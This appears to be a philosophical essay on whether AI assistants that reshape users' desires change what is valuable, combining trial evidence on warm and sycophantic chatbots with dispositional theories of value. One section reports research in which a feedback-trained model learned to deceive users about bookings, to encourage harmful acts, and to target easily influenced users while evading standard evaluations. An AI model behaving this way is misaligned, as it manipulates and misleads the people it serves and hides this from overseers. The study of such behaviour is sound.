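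Kirk and colleagues also classified individuals, and found that 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. I would not read that figure as the share of users developing a dependency, because it rests partly on trends in each person's weekly ratings over just four weeks, and chance variation must account for some of it. The difference between groups is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern.

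The results also differ from Ana's case. Ana gets more satisfaction than before once she wants clips, but in this trial wanting grew while liking fell, so the assistant was creating a desire that it satisfied less and less well.

In two of the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they wanted to share it with an AI or a human. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their choice, and afterwards asked about their future preferences. The analysis covered 944 people. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it in future, even when they had asked for a human.

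A five-minute chat could have this effect without changing anyone's tastes. Participants had expected humans to be more supportive than AI, and some may have found the AI more helpful than they expected, like someone who tries a restaurant they had wrongly assumed was bad.

In a longer study, Shi and colleagues worked with OpenAI and had 981 people talk to an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days. Participants' preferences for discussing personal matters shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. This shift is harder to explain by new information, because talking to an AI may teach people what AI can do but tells them little about other people. Participants may still have started to judge people by comparison with a listener who is always available.

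A person could come to prefer an AI because she enjoys it more or because she enjoys people less. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a trial whose main finding, given in the title, is some evidence for the second. Researchers randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. The no-AI group is an advantage over Kirk's trial, but it completed only the first and last surveys, so it can't serve as a baseline for the weekly measure of whether people preferred AI or humans for personal advice.

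### After people stop using the system

In a second trial by Kirk and colleagues, 1,506 people had a single session with one of the five versions, then no contact with it for a month. At the follow-up, people who had talked to a warm version were not significantly more likely to want AI companionship than those who had talked to a cold one (the difference was 1.3 points). The researchers had not asked this question on the day of the session, so the result could mean either that the conversation had no effect or that the effect had faded.

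The month of daily use produced a change in wanting, but Kirk and colleagues last measured that group at its final session. The group they measured after a gap had used the model only once. A month of conversations followed by a month without them would show whether the change lasts, but none of these studies did this. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports a survey of people about a year after they took part in a five-week experiment, but the study was designed to find out what predicts problematic use and did not include a period without AI.

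| Study | What it measured | Before and after? | Comparison | Period without the system | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, a month of use | Intention to seek AI companionship | Yes | Colder versions of the model | None | Not asked |
| Kirk and colleagues, one session | Intention to seek AI companionship | After only | Colder versions of the model | About a month | Not asked |
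| Shi and colleagues, five-minute chats | Choice between AI and a human | Yes | Human listener | None | Not asked |
| Cheng and colleagues, live conversations | Feeling in the right, willingness to make amends | After only | Less flattering model | None | Not asked |
| Zhao and colleagues | Loneliness, social contact, AI use | Yes | One day without AI | Two weeks | Only views on social changes |
| Sharma and colleagues | Handing judgements to the AI | No | None | None | Only regret that users volunteered |

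The evidence in the last column is the weakest. Kirk and colleagues asked people whether their intentions had changed over the month, but not whether they welcomed the change. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 42% of answers from the two-week group described better social interactions during the break, about the same share described little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed ones. These answers describe life without an assistant, but someone can enjoy the break and still endorse wanting the assistant back. The clearest disapproval comes from about 50 cases that Sharma and colleagues found, in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached and often regretted it at once. Some said the message "wasn't me", but they were disowning something they had done rather than a desire.

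### Whether reward produced the influence

None of these trials shows that a system influenced people because influence was rewarded. Kirk and colleagues set the warmth of their model, and Cheng and colleagues chose how much theirs would flatter. To study whether a system learns to influence people, researchers have to train it on feedback and see what it does.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did this with simulated users. They started from a small language model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations, and repeated the process. Within a few rounds it had learned to do harmful things that won approval:

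- When users said they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, it encouraged them.
- When a booking failed, it claimed that the booking had gone through, or tried to put the user off the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks and made them more likely to go ahead.

Williams and colleagues call users gameable if a model can get good feedback from them by harmful means. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation, encouraged harmful behaviour only with them, and treated everyone else appropriately. This supports the earlier suggestion that a system could raise its total score by influencing only the people who are easiest to influence.

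Such a system is also hard to detect. When 2% of users were gameable, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Adding safety data to the training didn't help much. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead steered people away from booking, which is harder to notice.

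These experiments show that rewarding approval can produce manipulation, but they are further from showing that it produces new desires. In the first task, the users already wanted to do the harmful thing. The smoking example comes nearest, but the researchers had built in the reward by making simulated users enjoy the harmful act and then rate the model more highly. Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, which would leave more room for slow influence, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much beyond the level reached with one or two steps. So the experiments don't test the kind of plan Ana's assistant would need, in which a loss at the start leads to a gain months later.

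The results from simulated users don't show whether real people also give higher ratings to answers that influence them, but there is fairly good evidence that people give higher ratings to flattery. In both experiments in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the flattering model again. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated, and found a higher share of thumbs-up ratings when users were handing over moral judgements or important decisions. This second finding is only a correlation, and people who seek verdicts from an assistant may also be generous raters. Ratings were lower than usual when there were signs that users had actually acted or judged against their own values, probably because those signs often included regret.

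High ratings for flattery don't guarantee that training will reinforce it. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over the user's judgement, then used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best answer to each. This barely changed the share of answers that took over the user's judgement. Anthropic had trained that reward model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, so one trained mainly on thumbs-up ratings might behave differently.

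The period over which a company collects ratings could also matter. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions lost about 0.37 points of their lead in each session. If that had continued in a straight line, which is a guess, the lead would have vanished in the seventh week, and the cold versions would have had the higher total across all ratings only after about twelve weeks. A company that trained on first impressions, or even on a month of ratings, would still have chosen the warm versions. One that rewarded continued use might choose them for longer, if people kept coming back to something they liked less. The trial doesn't show whether people would have done so, because the researchers fixed the number of sessions and paid people to attend.

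## What dispositional theories of value claim

The argument about Ana assumes, roughly, that what is valuable is what people are disposed to desire. Philosophers who defend dispositional theories claim something more specific, and the details affect whether clips become valuable once she craves them. In 1989, Michael Smith, David Lewis and Mark Johnston published three papers together as *Dispositional Theories of Value*. They had discussed the subject at length but still disagreed.

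Lewis's theory is the closest to the rough premise. Lewis holds in *Dispositional theories of value* (reprinted 1999) that something is a value exactly when it belongs to the appropriate category and we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. This definition leaves open what valuing is, what the appropriate category is, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds necessarily.

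### Lewis's five answers

For Lewis, valuing something means desiring to desire it, as Nolan explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* (2021). The smoker who wishes that she did not want a cigarette desires it without valuing it. A man who finds opera dull and wishes that it moved him values opera without desiring it. (If he wants to like opera only because his boss does, it seems wrong to say that he values it, so the definition presumably has to exclude ulterior motives.)

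If valuing is a desire about desires, values must belong to the category of things a person can desire. Lewis thought that every desire is in some way about the person who has it. In 1991 letters that Nolan discusses, Lewis distinguished trying to be courageous oneself from trying to make courage widespread. Two people share a goal if they both want courage to be widespread, but not if each wants to be courageous. Ana wants to play the cello herself, and a world full of other cellists would not satisfy that desire. So the candidate values in her case are playing the cello and spending her evenings on clips.

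The ideal conditions are those of the fullest imaginative acquaintance, which roughly means that the person vividly and thoroughly imagines how things would be if she had what she is considering. Someone who thinks life on a remote island would be worth having would need to imagine the winter gales, the cancelled ferries and the neighbours who know her business, as well as the beach. Island life is a value, at least for her, if she would then want to want it. Full-information theories emphasise a different requirement, which is knowing all the facts about the island.

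People already find out what they value in something like this way. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, describes the standard method as getting clear on what a thing is like and seeing whether one responds, emotionally and motivationally, in a way that gives at least a second-hand experience of valuing it. Lewis's theory defines values in terms of this kind of method.

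Who "we" are may depend on how widely people share these dispositions. Someone who calls friendship a value can speak for everyone if everyone who fully imagined it would want to want it. But if people respond differently to solitude, someone who calls it a value may be speaking only for herself. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this lack of convergence a recurring problem for dispositional theories.

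Lewis offers the equivalence as a definition, not as a correlation that just happens to hold, so there is no further fact about value that our dispositions could fail to match. A smoke alarm is different. A good one sounds if and only if there is smoke, but a fault could make it sound when there is none. If the equivalence is a definition, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed. Lewis says that his theory does not quite imply this, but that it "comes too close for comfort". The implication depends partly on whether "we" refers to people as they actually are or as they would have been.

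### Why the theory is attractive

The theory explains value using only psychological facts. If friendship is a value, it is because of how people would respond if they fully imagined it, so a complete description of the world would not need to list its value separately.

The theory also connects value with motivation. Suppose someone recognises that patience is a value and wants to want to be patient. Even if she has no desire to be patient this afternoon, she is not indifferent to patience, because she wishes she had that desire. When her desires match the desires she wants to have, she will be motivated to pursue what she values. Nolan points out that the connection is indirect, since what is valuable depends on what she would want to want under ideal conditions, and she may never be in those conditions.

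This indirectness is useful because it allows for people to be mistaken about what is valuable. A teenager may think that fame is a value because he has imagined the applause but not the photographers outside his house. He may want to want fame and still be mistaken, if full acquaintance with it would make him stop wanting to want it. A whole society could make the same mistake if nobody in it had fully imagined what fame is like.

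### How a system could affect Lewis's answers

An AI system could influence what people desire, which desires they want to have, what they are acquainted with, or who counts as "we". These influences would have very different effects on what is valuable.

By the third month, Ana wants only clips. If she would rather still want the cello, she does not value clips in Lewis's sense. The first step of the five-step argument is therefore false on Lewis's theory, because being disposed to desire something is not enough to make it a value. This also limits what the existing experiments can show. The month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots did not ask people whether they wanted to want AI companionship, so its results do not establish that anything became a value.

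The assistant could go on to change Ana's desires about her desires. Whenever she felt guilty about her cello, it might tell her that listening widely is a musical education of its own, until she was glad to be someone who loves clips. Developers would not directly reward this if they scored the assistant on clicks, since she clicks on the clips either way. They might if they scored it on continued use, because someone at ease with a craving is probably less likely to delete the app.

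Even then, Lewis's definition counts clips as a value only if Ana would also have her new wish under ideal conditions. If the wish would disappear once she vividly imagined ten more years of clips, with the cello in the attic, she is wrong that clips are a value. The argument has most force against Lewis if the wish would survive and "we" includes only Ana, because his definition then counts the clips as a value.

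The assistant could also control what Ana is acquainted with. It could show her beginners scraping through scales and never a quartet enjoying itself. That would change her beliefs about what is valuable without changing what is valuable, because the definition depends on how she would respond to the fullest acquaintance, whatever she has actually seen. (Months of exposure might change that response too, but then the assistant would have altered her disposition as well as her information.)

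Other dispositional theories give less protection here. Svavarsdóttir considers one on which a thing has value if it evokes the right response in a person who is as clear about it as her situation allows. An assistant that reduced what Ana could find out would lower that standard. This theory also treats valuing as an attitude to the thing itself, so Ana would not have to want her craving. But the attitude would have to support emotions and motives that are stable across time and circumstances, so a craving that faded a week after she deleted the app would not qualify.

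If "we" are a large group, changing Ana alone might not change what counts as a value. Suppose that nearly everyone who fully imagined both lives would want to want the cello. Once the assistant has changed her, Ana is an exception, so when she calls clips valuable, she is either wrong or speaking only for herself. A system with hundreds of millions of users might shift the whole group's dispositions. A personalised system might instead change each person's dispositions in a different direction. Nothing new would then become a value for everyone, but people could call fewer things valuable on each other's behalf.

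### Smith and Johnston on reason

Smith's paper is about what is right, which is narrower than what is valuable. Smith starts from three claims that each look plausible but seem inconsistent when combined: moral judgements express beliefs, making such a judgement necessarily involves having some motive to act on it, and motives require desires. They seem inconsistent because beliefs and desires are separate states, so it is unclear how having a particular belief could guarantee a desire.

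A dispositional theory can explain the link between believing that an act is right and desiring to do it. If believing that an act is right means believing that one would desire to do it under suitable conditions, then the belief is itself about desire. Someone who has the belief but lacks the desire is to that extent irrational, perhaps because of exhaustion or despair.

On Smith's theory, the suitable conditions are those in which a person deliberates in accordance with valid principles of reason, and an act is right if and only if she would desire to do it under those conditions. His example is a principle of limited altruism: if someone is in pain and you can relieve it by doing something, then doing it is desirable, other things being equal. If this principle is valid, a person who knows she could relieve someone's pain but has no desire to is making a mistake, like someone who wants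 an end but has no desire for the means.

Smith argues that people do think of morality in this way, using an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot. During the siege of Leningrad, the citizens defended their city because they loved it. Foot thought that moral people could be like them, devoted to justice and liberty even if reason did not require it. Smith uses the example to argue that moral concern is different from the citizens' love. If someone had asked them why they loved Leningrad and not Berlin, they could have said only that they grew up there, and this would not have troubled them. They could not sensibly have disapproved of Berliners for loving Berlin. But a person who fights for justice would be alarmed to learn that her concern came only from her upbringing. She could still dislike people who care nothing for justice, but she could no longer claim that they were making a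 mistake.

Ana's craving for clips has an explanation of the Leningrad kind, since it came from what the assistant played her. Her desire for the cello may have one too, if she grew up hearing her father practise. So Smith's distinction gives no reason to prefer the cello. It bears more on whether changing her was permissible. If valid principles of reason forbid changing someone's desires without her knowledge, then doing so is wrong however pleased Ana is afterwards. A system could not make a wrong act right by changing what people want, though it could lead them to misjudge what is right by misleading them about the facts or weakening their ability to deliberate.

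This protection depends on the principles. Lewis doubted that it would help to count the disposition to value genuine values as part of "rationality". Smith accepts that if no such principles are valid, every judgement that an act is right is, strictly speaking, false, unless people revise the concept of rightness. One revision he mentions is a relativist dispositional theory without the appeal to reason. On that theory, what is right could again depend on people's upbringing, and therefore on the AI systems that help to shape them.

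Smith does not see his theory of rightness as a rival to Lewis's theory of value. *Exploring the Implications of the Dispositional Theory of Value* (Smith 2009) later states a version for desirability in general. On this version, to judge something desirable in certain circumstances is to believe that one would want it in those circumstances if one were in a certain state. This covers clips and cellos as well as moral acts. How much an AI system could influence whether one would want something in that state depends on what the state is.

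Johnston (1989) also connects value with reasons. On his account, roughly, something is a value if practical reason supports valuing it, so clips would not become a value just because a system had instilled a disposition to value them.

Johnston also made an argument about causes, which López de Sa discusses in *The Case against Evaluative Realism* (2006). If a thing's value depends on what people are disposed to value in the circumstances in question, then its value cannot cause them to have that disposition. López de Sa, who favours a version of Lewis's theory, accepts this because he thinks value does not intuitively belong in such causal explanations. He seems to be right about the clips. Two months of exposure explain Ana's craving, and adding that clips are valuable would explain nothing more. The cello is a harder case, since people often say they came to love an instrument because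 they discovered how good it was to play.

### Whether values could differ from what we are disposed to value

Lewis's theory allows many mistakes about value, but it holds that anything we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions is a value, so we can't all be wrong to value it.

Svavarsdóttir quotes Lewis's defence of this consequence. Lewis observes that when people investigate what is valuable, they ignore any supposed possibility that values differ from what they are disposed to value. On his theory, they ignore it because "no such possibility exists". He grants that counterexamples are not obviously impossible, but he asks for a detailed story about something specific that is a value though we are not disposed to value it, or that is not a value though we are disposed to value it. He says he has no idea how to fill in such a story.

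Svavarsdóttir first challenges the claim that people ignore the possibility. Someone can care about having extremely clean and neat surroundings and still doubt that this is of great value. Lewis could reply that such a person may wish she cared less, in which case she does not value tidiness in his sense. Or tidiness may be a minor value, and according to Nolan, Lewis declined to say how values balance against each other. The challenge is more serious if she has fully imagined a messier life, still wants to care about tidiness, and still wonders whether it is worth the trouble, because her doubt does not seem confused.

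Svavarsdóttir's second challenge uses theology to provide the details Lewis asked for. One such story might be that God made people for a life of humility, but they are so proud by nature that even the fullest acquaintance with it would not make them want to want it. A believer could say that humility is valuable anyway, and an atheist could understand the claim. That counts against Lewis's theory as an account of what people ordinarily mean by "value", although he could reply that an understandable story can still describe something impossible. Svavarsdóttir concludes that he has not successfully defended his theory as an analysis of the ordinary concept.

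A similar story about AI systems needs no theology. Suppose that assistants changed everyone so thoroughly that, after fully imagining both lives, they would all want to want clips. Many people today would say that clips were still no more worth wanting than before. This story is detailed and specific, and it seems to describe people disposed to value something that is not a value. A defender of Lewis could accept that clips would be valuable in that world, or insist on judging them by people's actual dispositions.

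Svavarsdóttir says defenders could instead admit that the theory departs from the ordinary concept of value and recommend it as a reform. They would still face what she calls the "So What?" objection. A person who learns she is disposed to value something can apparently still ask why that should matter when she is deciding whether to keep valuing it.

Svavarsdóttir suggests that they answer by rethinking the purpose of asking what is valuable. The purpose may be to go through the imagining and responding oneself. An oracle who announced the correct answer would save people trouble if the answer were all they wanted, but would otherwise be as unwelcome as someone who names the killer when you are on the first page of a thriller. An assistant that perfectly predicted what Ana would value could spoil her inquiry in the same way, even if it never changed her desires.

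An analysis of the ordinary concept of value has to fit that concept, even if the concept is easy to exploit. Someone who proposes the theory as a reform can instead choose which dispositions count, and has good reason to exclude at least some of those that a system instils to make its own output valuable.

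## Whether value changes when dispositions change

According to step 3 of the argument, an AI system that changes what people are disposed to desire also changes what is valuable. In the hardest case for Lewis's theory, the changed Ana would want to want the clips even under ideal conditions, and "we" includes only her or people whom assistants have changed in the same way. Whether the clips have become valuable then depends on whether the theory uses her old dispositions or her new ones.

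A non-rigid reading uses whatever dispositions people have at the time and place in question. A rigid reading judges everything by one fixed set of dispositions. If D(t) stands for the dispositions that people have at time t, the two readings are:

- Non-rigid: something is valuable at t if and only if people with dispositions D(t) would value it under ideal conditions.
- Rigid: something is valuable at t if and only if people with dispositions D(t₀) would value it under ideal conditions, where t₀ stays the same whatever t is.

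Step 3 follows from the non-rigid reading, because the assistant changes D(t), but it doesn't follow from the rigid one. On the rigid reading, if t₀ comes before the assistant's influence, the assistant changes what Ana values without changing what is valuable.

### Depraved reactions

In *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, Vallentyne (1995) shows what is wrong with the non-rigid reading by applying it to morality. Suppose that whether an action is wrong depends on how members of the agent's society would respond to it at the time. If something made them all approve of torture for fun, torture for fun would be permissible in their society. Vallentyne calls this result crazy. He says that such people are morally depraved and that their responses are irrelevant.

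He imagines causes such as mutations and a change in the atmosphere that affects people's characters. An AI system that millions of people talk to every day is a less fanciful cause, although nobody has shown that such a system has changed people anywhere near this much.

The number of people a system would have to change depends on the details of the theory. In the simplest version, an action is wrong only if every member of the society would disapprove of it, and permissible only if every member would approve. A system that got a single person to approve of torture would therefore stop torture from being wrong, though it would have to change everyone to make torture permissible. If only some people approved, torture would be neither wrong nor permissible. Vallentyne accepts such a middle category as long as it stays small, and his example is a disputed form of affirmative action. That seems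 reasonable for disagreements that people reach by themselves, but it is harder to accept when a company could produce the disagreement by changing one person.

A defender of the non-rigid reading could count only the responses people would have if they were fully informed, rational and benevolent. Benevolent people would presumably disapprove of torture even if a system had given them a taste for watching it. But if the result still depends partly on people's actual dispositions, a system can still change what is valuable by changing those dispositions. Being benevolent doesn't make people prefer cellos to clips, for instance, so this kind of idealisation could resolve the torture case without resolving Ana's.

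Vallentyne also thinks a non-rigid account may suit judgements made from the agent's own perspective. In month six, we can reasonably ask whether Ana is acting sensibly given what she now cares about, separately from whether clips are worth caring about. The answer should be based on her current dispositions.

The torture example is strong evidence against a non-rigid reading of morality, but weaker evidence against a non-rigid reading of other kinds of value. If people everywhere permanently stopped laughing at a certain kind of joke, it wouldn't be crazy to say that those jokes were no longer worth telling. Music clips seem closer to jokes than to torture. A philosopher could therefore use a rigid reading for right and wrong and a non-rigid one for entertainment. Step 3 would then be true of the clips, but Ana's new tastes wouldn't affect whether it was wrong to change her without asking.

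### How a fixed standard works

Vallentyne explains rigidity by comparison with the word "water". People recognise water as the clear stuff they drink and that flows in rivers. On a view he adapts from the philosopher Saul Kripke, the word refers to whatever has the same chemical structure as that stuff, which is H₂O. Suppose that in a thousand years a different clear liquid fills the rivers and people drink that instead. As we use the word, those rivers will contain no water, because its reference is fixed by what we drink here and now, not by what people drink at other times.

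On a rigid reading, people's disapproval picks out some feature of actions, such as inflicting pain for fun, and actions with that feature are wrong even when everyone approves of them. If Ana's dispositions before the change set the standard, they pick out features of playing the cello, perhaps the slow growth of a skill. Clips lack those features, no matter how much she later craves them.

Ideal observer theories also fix the standard. They say, roughly, that an action is wrong if a hypothetical, perfectly rational and benevolent being would disapprove of it. The same being judges every action at every time, so Vallentyne classes these theories as rigid. Because the being is hypothetical, no AI system could corrupt it. But Vallentyne adds that real people are so unlike this being that it is unclear why its responses should matter to them.

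A fixed principle can require different treatment for different people. Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, points out that the same teasing may be harmless to someone thick-skinned and cruel to someone sensitive. "Don't be cruel" applies to both of them, and they differ only in what hurts them. Similarly, if Ana came to depend on her clips, taking them away overnight might become cruel. The assistant would have changed what a fixed principle requires of the people around her, which could easily look like a change in value.

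If a town that loved tea came to love coffee, the townspeople's earlier dispositions would probably favour serving coffee, since people who love tea usually also think that guests should get what they enjoy. A rigid reading can therefore take account of new desires, giving them whatever weight the fixed dispositions would give them.

### Whether a rigid theory is still dispositional

Rigid accounts avoid depraved reactions, but Vallentyne argues that they do so by becoming a form of objectivism, in which people's dispositions only help to identify a standard that doesn't depend on them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

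1. People disapprove of actions because of features the actions have. If several features each produce disapproval, they can be combined into one: "deceives someone, or breaks an agreement, or inflicts pain".
2. On a rigid account, the people and the conditions never vary. So in every possible situation, exactly the same actions are wrong as have the combined feature.
3. If two attributes necessarily belong to exactly the same things, they are the same attribute.
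4. So wrongness is the combined feature, which an action can have whatever anyone's dispositions are.

Vallentyne counts Lewis, Michael Smith and Johnston among the defenders of rigid accounts, and notes that Lewis calls his own account subjectivist. If the argument works, that label is misleading. Vallentyne still thinks rigid accounts are useful, because they can explain which features people care about when they make moral judgements and how to discover those features.

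The third step is the most doubtful. Vallentyne stipulates this sense of "attribute" and acknowledges another in which being green and heavy differs from being heavy and green because the parts are in a different order. So his conclusion holds in one important sense of "attribute" but may fail in others.

Spencer Smith (2024), in *On the Metaphysics of Relation-Response Properties*, gives a reason to prefer one of the others. Acting wrongly from ill will may make someone blameworthy, but being blameworthy consists in being worthy of blame. The paper treats "desirable" as a word of the same kind. In Ana's case, the growth of a skill might make the cello valuable, while its being valuable consists in how people with certain dispositions would respond. A defender of the rigid reading could then say that value still involves responses. This would gain the defender little, since Spencer Smith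 also argues that accepting such a structure leaves most of the dispute over response-dependence unsettled.

The outcome doesn't affect step 3, because the assistant can't change the cello's value by changing Ana, whether that value is a feature of the cello or a relation between the cello and a fixed set of dispositions. But the objection could undermine the motive for holding a dispositional theory at all.

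Dispositional theories appeal partly because they link value to motivation, but the rigid reading weakens that link for anyone whose dispositions have changed. In month six, Ana could work out that clips are worthless by the standard of her old dispositions and still not wish to want anything else. She would be in much the same position as someone who learns that something is objectively valuable but isn't motivated by it.

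### What people could say after the change

Lewis imagines that people might have been disposed, under ideal conditions, to value seasickness and petty sleaze above everything else. On a rigid reading, these things still would not have been values, because the standard is what people are actually disposed to value. But Lewis says that rigidifying seems "more to hinder the expression of our worry than to make it go away" (quoted in Koons).

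The worry returns when we consider what people could say after their dispositions change. In month one, Ana says that clips are not worth wanting. In month six, she still uses "worth wanting" for whatever she is disposed to value as she speaks, but she now says that clips are worth wanting and that she used to be mistaken. She can also give the same rigid reply, that clips would still have been worth wanting even if she had kept her old dispositions, so the reply gives no reason to favour the earlier Ana over the later one.

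In his 1989 paper, Michael Smith makes a similar point about morality. Someone who cares about justice may dislike even a possible version of himself who cares only for himself. That version would dislike him in return, and each would find the other's attitude peculiar. So judging other possible selves by one's present attitudes doesn't make those attitudes any less arbitrary.

Smith compares this with his dislike of people who constantly grin, which he would readily consider losing if someone gave him a method and a motive. If Ana's love of the cello is no better supported than that, she might consider losing it too, since the assistant has a method to offer and the extra satisfaction might be a motive. Smith uses the Leningrad example to argue that moral concern is different, because people believe they can justify it. A rigid reading doesn't provide such a justification by itself.

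A dispositional theorist might reply that ideal conditions would remove the arbitrariness, since with full information and full imaginative acquaintance everyone would reach the same answers, including the people whose dispositions had changed. Koons argues that this is too optimistic, because what people would value under ideal conditions depends on their existing moral commitments. A person committed to animal rights would probably still condemn eating animals, while someone without that commitment might not condemn painless killing for food. Koons calls the assumption that ideal conditions would reveal dispositions untouched by upbringing and earlier commitments "the myth of the innocent disposition."

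Koons considers two ways to repair the theory. The first is to include the right moral commitments in the ideal conditions, but that is circular, since the theory was supposed to determine which commitments are right. The second is to rely on the responses of hypothetical people with no prior commitments, but he thinks those responses would be far too crude to settle many moral questions.

If Koons is right, the dispositions that a rigid reading fixes already include the effects of parents, schools and advertising, and for many people, years of recommended videos. A theorist can't defend Ana's love of the cello by saying that nobody influenced it. Koons doesn't show how often people would still disagree under ideal conditions. His example makes it likely that they sometimes would, and that some commitments would survive, but this doesn't show that a craving instilled by a system would survive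 too.

Koons's objection also matters more for morality than for how Ana spends her evenings. He assumes that moral questions have one right answer for everybody, and he rejects theories that base moral truth on feelings or desires because they can't guarantee this. He allows that feelings can be evidence of what is right and that morality may need some benevolence to get started. Few people expect a single right answer about whether to spend an evening playing the cello, so a theorist could accept his conclusion about morality and keep a dispositional theory of the value of hobbies.

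### Choosing a date

Lewis's example of seasickness concerns a merely possible world, which the word "actually" excludes. But Ana's change happens in the actual world, so her ambition in month one and her craving in month six are both actual dispositions. A theory based on her actual dispositions must therefore also specify a time to determine which of them count.

One option, which Vallentyne describes, is to judge every action by how the speaker's society would respond at the time the claim is made. He classes this account as rigid because each claim applies one set of dispositions to all actions, past and future. However, the set can differ from one claim to the next. He compares this with the sentence "I am here", which expresses something different when another person says it. "Clips are valuable" could then be false when said in January and true when said in June, even though neither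 speaker would be saying that the value of clips had changed.

A theorist could prevent value from changing with people's dispositions by always using the dispositions of those who first spoke of value or wrongness. Vallentyne mentions this option, which he models on Kripke's idea that later uses of a name depend on an original naming. No AI system could then change the standard. But it is hard to see why the first speakers should have authority over everyone since. Koons maintains that slavery merited outrage even if most people at some time could not feel any. If the first speakers could not feel it even under ideal conditions, a standard based on their responses would never condemn slavery.

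Value could instead depend on the person's dispositions just before the system begins to influence them. This fits most people's reaction to Ana's case, but it causes trouble in the reverse case, where she starts out wanting only clips and the assistant interests her in the cello. By her original dispositions, the cello might be worthless, because it would be valuable only if she would already have wanted to want it once she fully imagined playing it. This approach therefore leaves room for discovering things that one was already disposed to value, but not for acquiring new capacities to value things. For people who have used video feeds since early childhood, it would also mean judging their adult lives by a small child's dispositions.

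Dispositional theories don't by themselves specify the date at which a person's dispositions determine what is valuable for her, so any choice of date needs a reason. Someone who picks a date before an AI assistant influenced her presumably thinks its influence was worse than the earlier influence of her parents and teachers. That may well be true, but the fact that the assistant's influence came later doesn't show it.

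A theorist could instead leave the standard non-rigid. One can claim that value judgements make sense only in relation to people's responses without also claiming that the link between value and response holds in every possible world, or that the word "value" refers rigidly. Such a theorist wouldn't need to pick a date at which people's dispositions set the standard, but would need another way to exclude depraved reactions, perhaps stricter conditions on which responses count.

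### Letting each person judge by their own dispositions

If the standard depends on the time of speaking, Ana in month one and Ana in month six do not contradict each other. The earlier Ana means that clips don't suit her dispositions then, and the later Ana means that they suit her dispositions now. Both can be right, just as someone can truly say "I'm hungry" before lunch and "I'm not hungry" after it. Yet the later Ana seems to be rejecting what she used to think. Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, treats this loss of disagreement as a problem for all theories on which part of a claim's meaning comes from its context, and argues that two alternatives that promise to solve it fail to do so.

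Egan sees two dangers for a dispositional theory of value when people's dispositions differ. If a value has to produce the right response in everybody, there may be no values. If it has to do so only in some people, there may be only value-for-me and value-for-you, and people who seem to be arguing about value are talking about different things. Egan's relativist version of the theory is meant to avoid both dangers, so that people with different dispositions can still disagree about value.

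*What Kind of Relativism is Right for You?* (Egan, 2021) compares several ways in which a subject could be less than fully objective. John MacFarlane's relativism concerns when people may assert something and when they must take it back. On this view, Ana can correctly assert in month one that clips are worthless, because the claim is true by the standard she has then. By month six it is false by her new standard, so she has to retract it. The assistant would have made her take back a claim she was right to make, without giving her any new evidence about clips.

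Egan's own view is mainly about thought. He holds that sincerely accepting that Vegemite is tasty involves ascribing something to oneself, such as a disposition to enjoy its taste. If value works the same way, someone who believes that clips are valuable self-ascribes a disposition to value them under suitable conditions. The earlier Ana can then be right to reject this belief and the later Ana right to hold it. Their views are still incompatible, because nobody can have the disposition and lack it at the same time. No further fact about clips makes one of them right for everyone.

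This version doesn't obviously support step 3. If Ana judges every month by the dispositions she has when she makes the judgement, then in month one she will say that clips are never worth wanting, and in month six that they always were. She would say that clips became valuable only if she judged each month by the dispositions she had in that month, which is the non-rigid reading. Egan worries about having recommended the same treatment for quite different subjects, and the treatment does seem more natural for Vegemite, and perhaps for clips, than for torture.

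The table below shows whether Ana's clips are valuable under each reading. It assumes that, under ideal conditions, she would reject clips before the change and value them after it, and that she was not originally disposed to give any weight to what she might enjoy later.

| Reading | Are clips valuable before the change? | Are clips valuable after it? | Does the reading support step 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
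| Non-rigid: her dispositions at the time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Non-rigid, with further idealisation | No | Only if the new disposition survives it | Only in that case |
| Rigid: her dispositions before the change | No | No | No |
| Rigid: her dispositions after the change | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rigid: her dispositions when she speaks | No, if she speaks in month one; yes, if in month six | The same | No |
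| Relativist: her dispositions when she judges | No, if she judges in month one; yes, if in month six | The same | No |

Only the non-rigid readings support step 3, but someone defending the assistant may not need it. Step 4 is the claim that the system has delivered something of value. If the standard depends on the dispositions people have when they speak or judge, the changed Ana can truly say this in month six, even though she can't truly say that the clips became valuable. People whom the assistant hasn't changed could still truly deny it, but if assistants had changed everyone, nobody could. A standard fixed before the change also blocks step 4, so it matters a lot whether anyone can justify that date.

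## Telling a revealed desire from an installed one

Suppose a recommender plays a man his first opera, and within a few weeks he wants to hear more. He may have been disposed to like opera all along without having had the chance to find out. Or the recommender may have turned him into someone who likes it. His preference is an induced one either way, since he would have lacked it without the system. But a revealed desire comes from a disposition that the person already had, while an installed desire comes from a new one. (A "revealed preference", in Gabriel's list of targets, is something else: a preference that someone's behaviour shows.)

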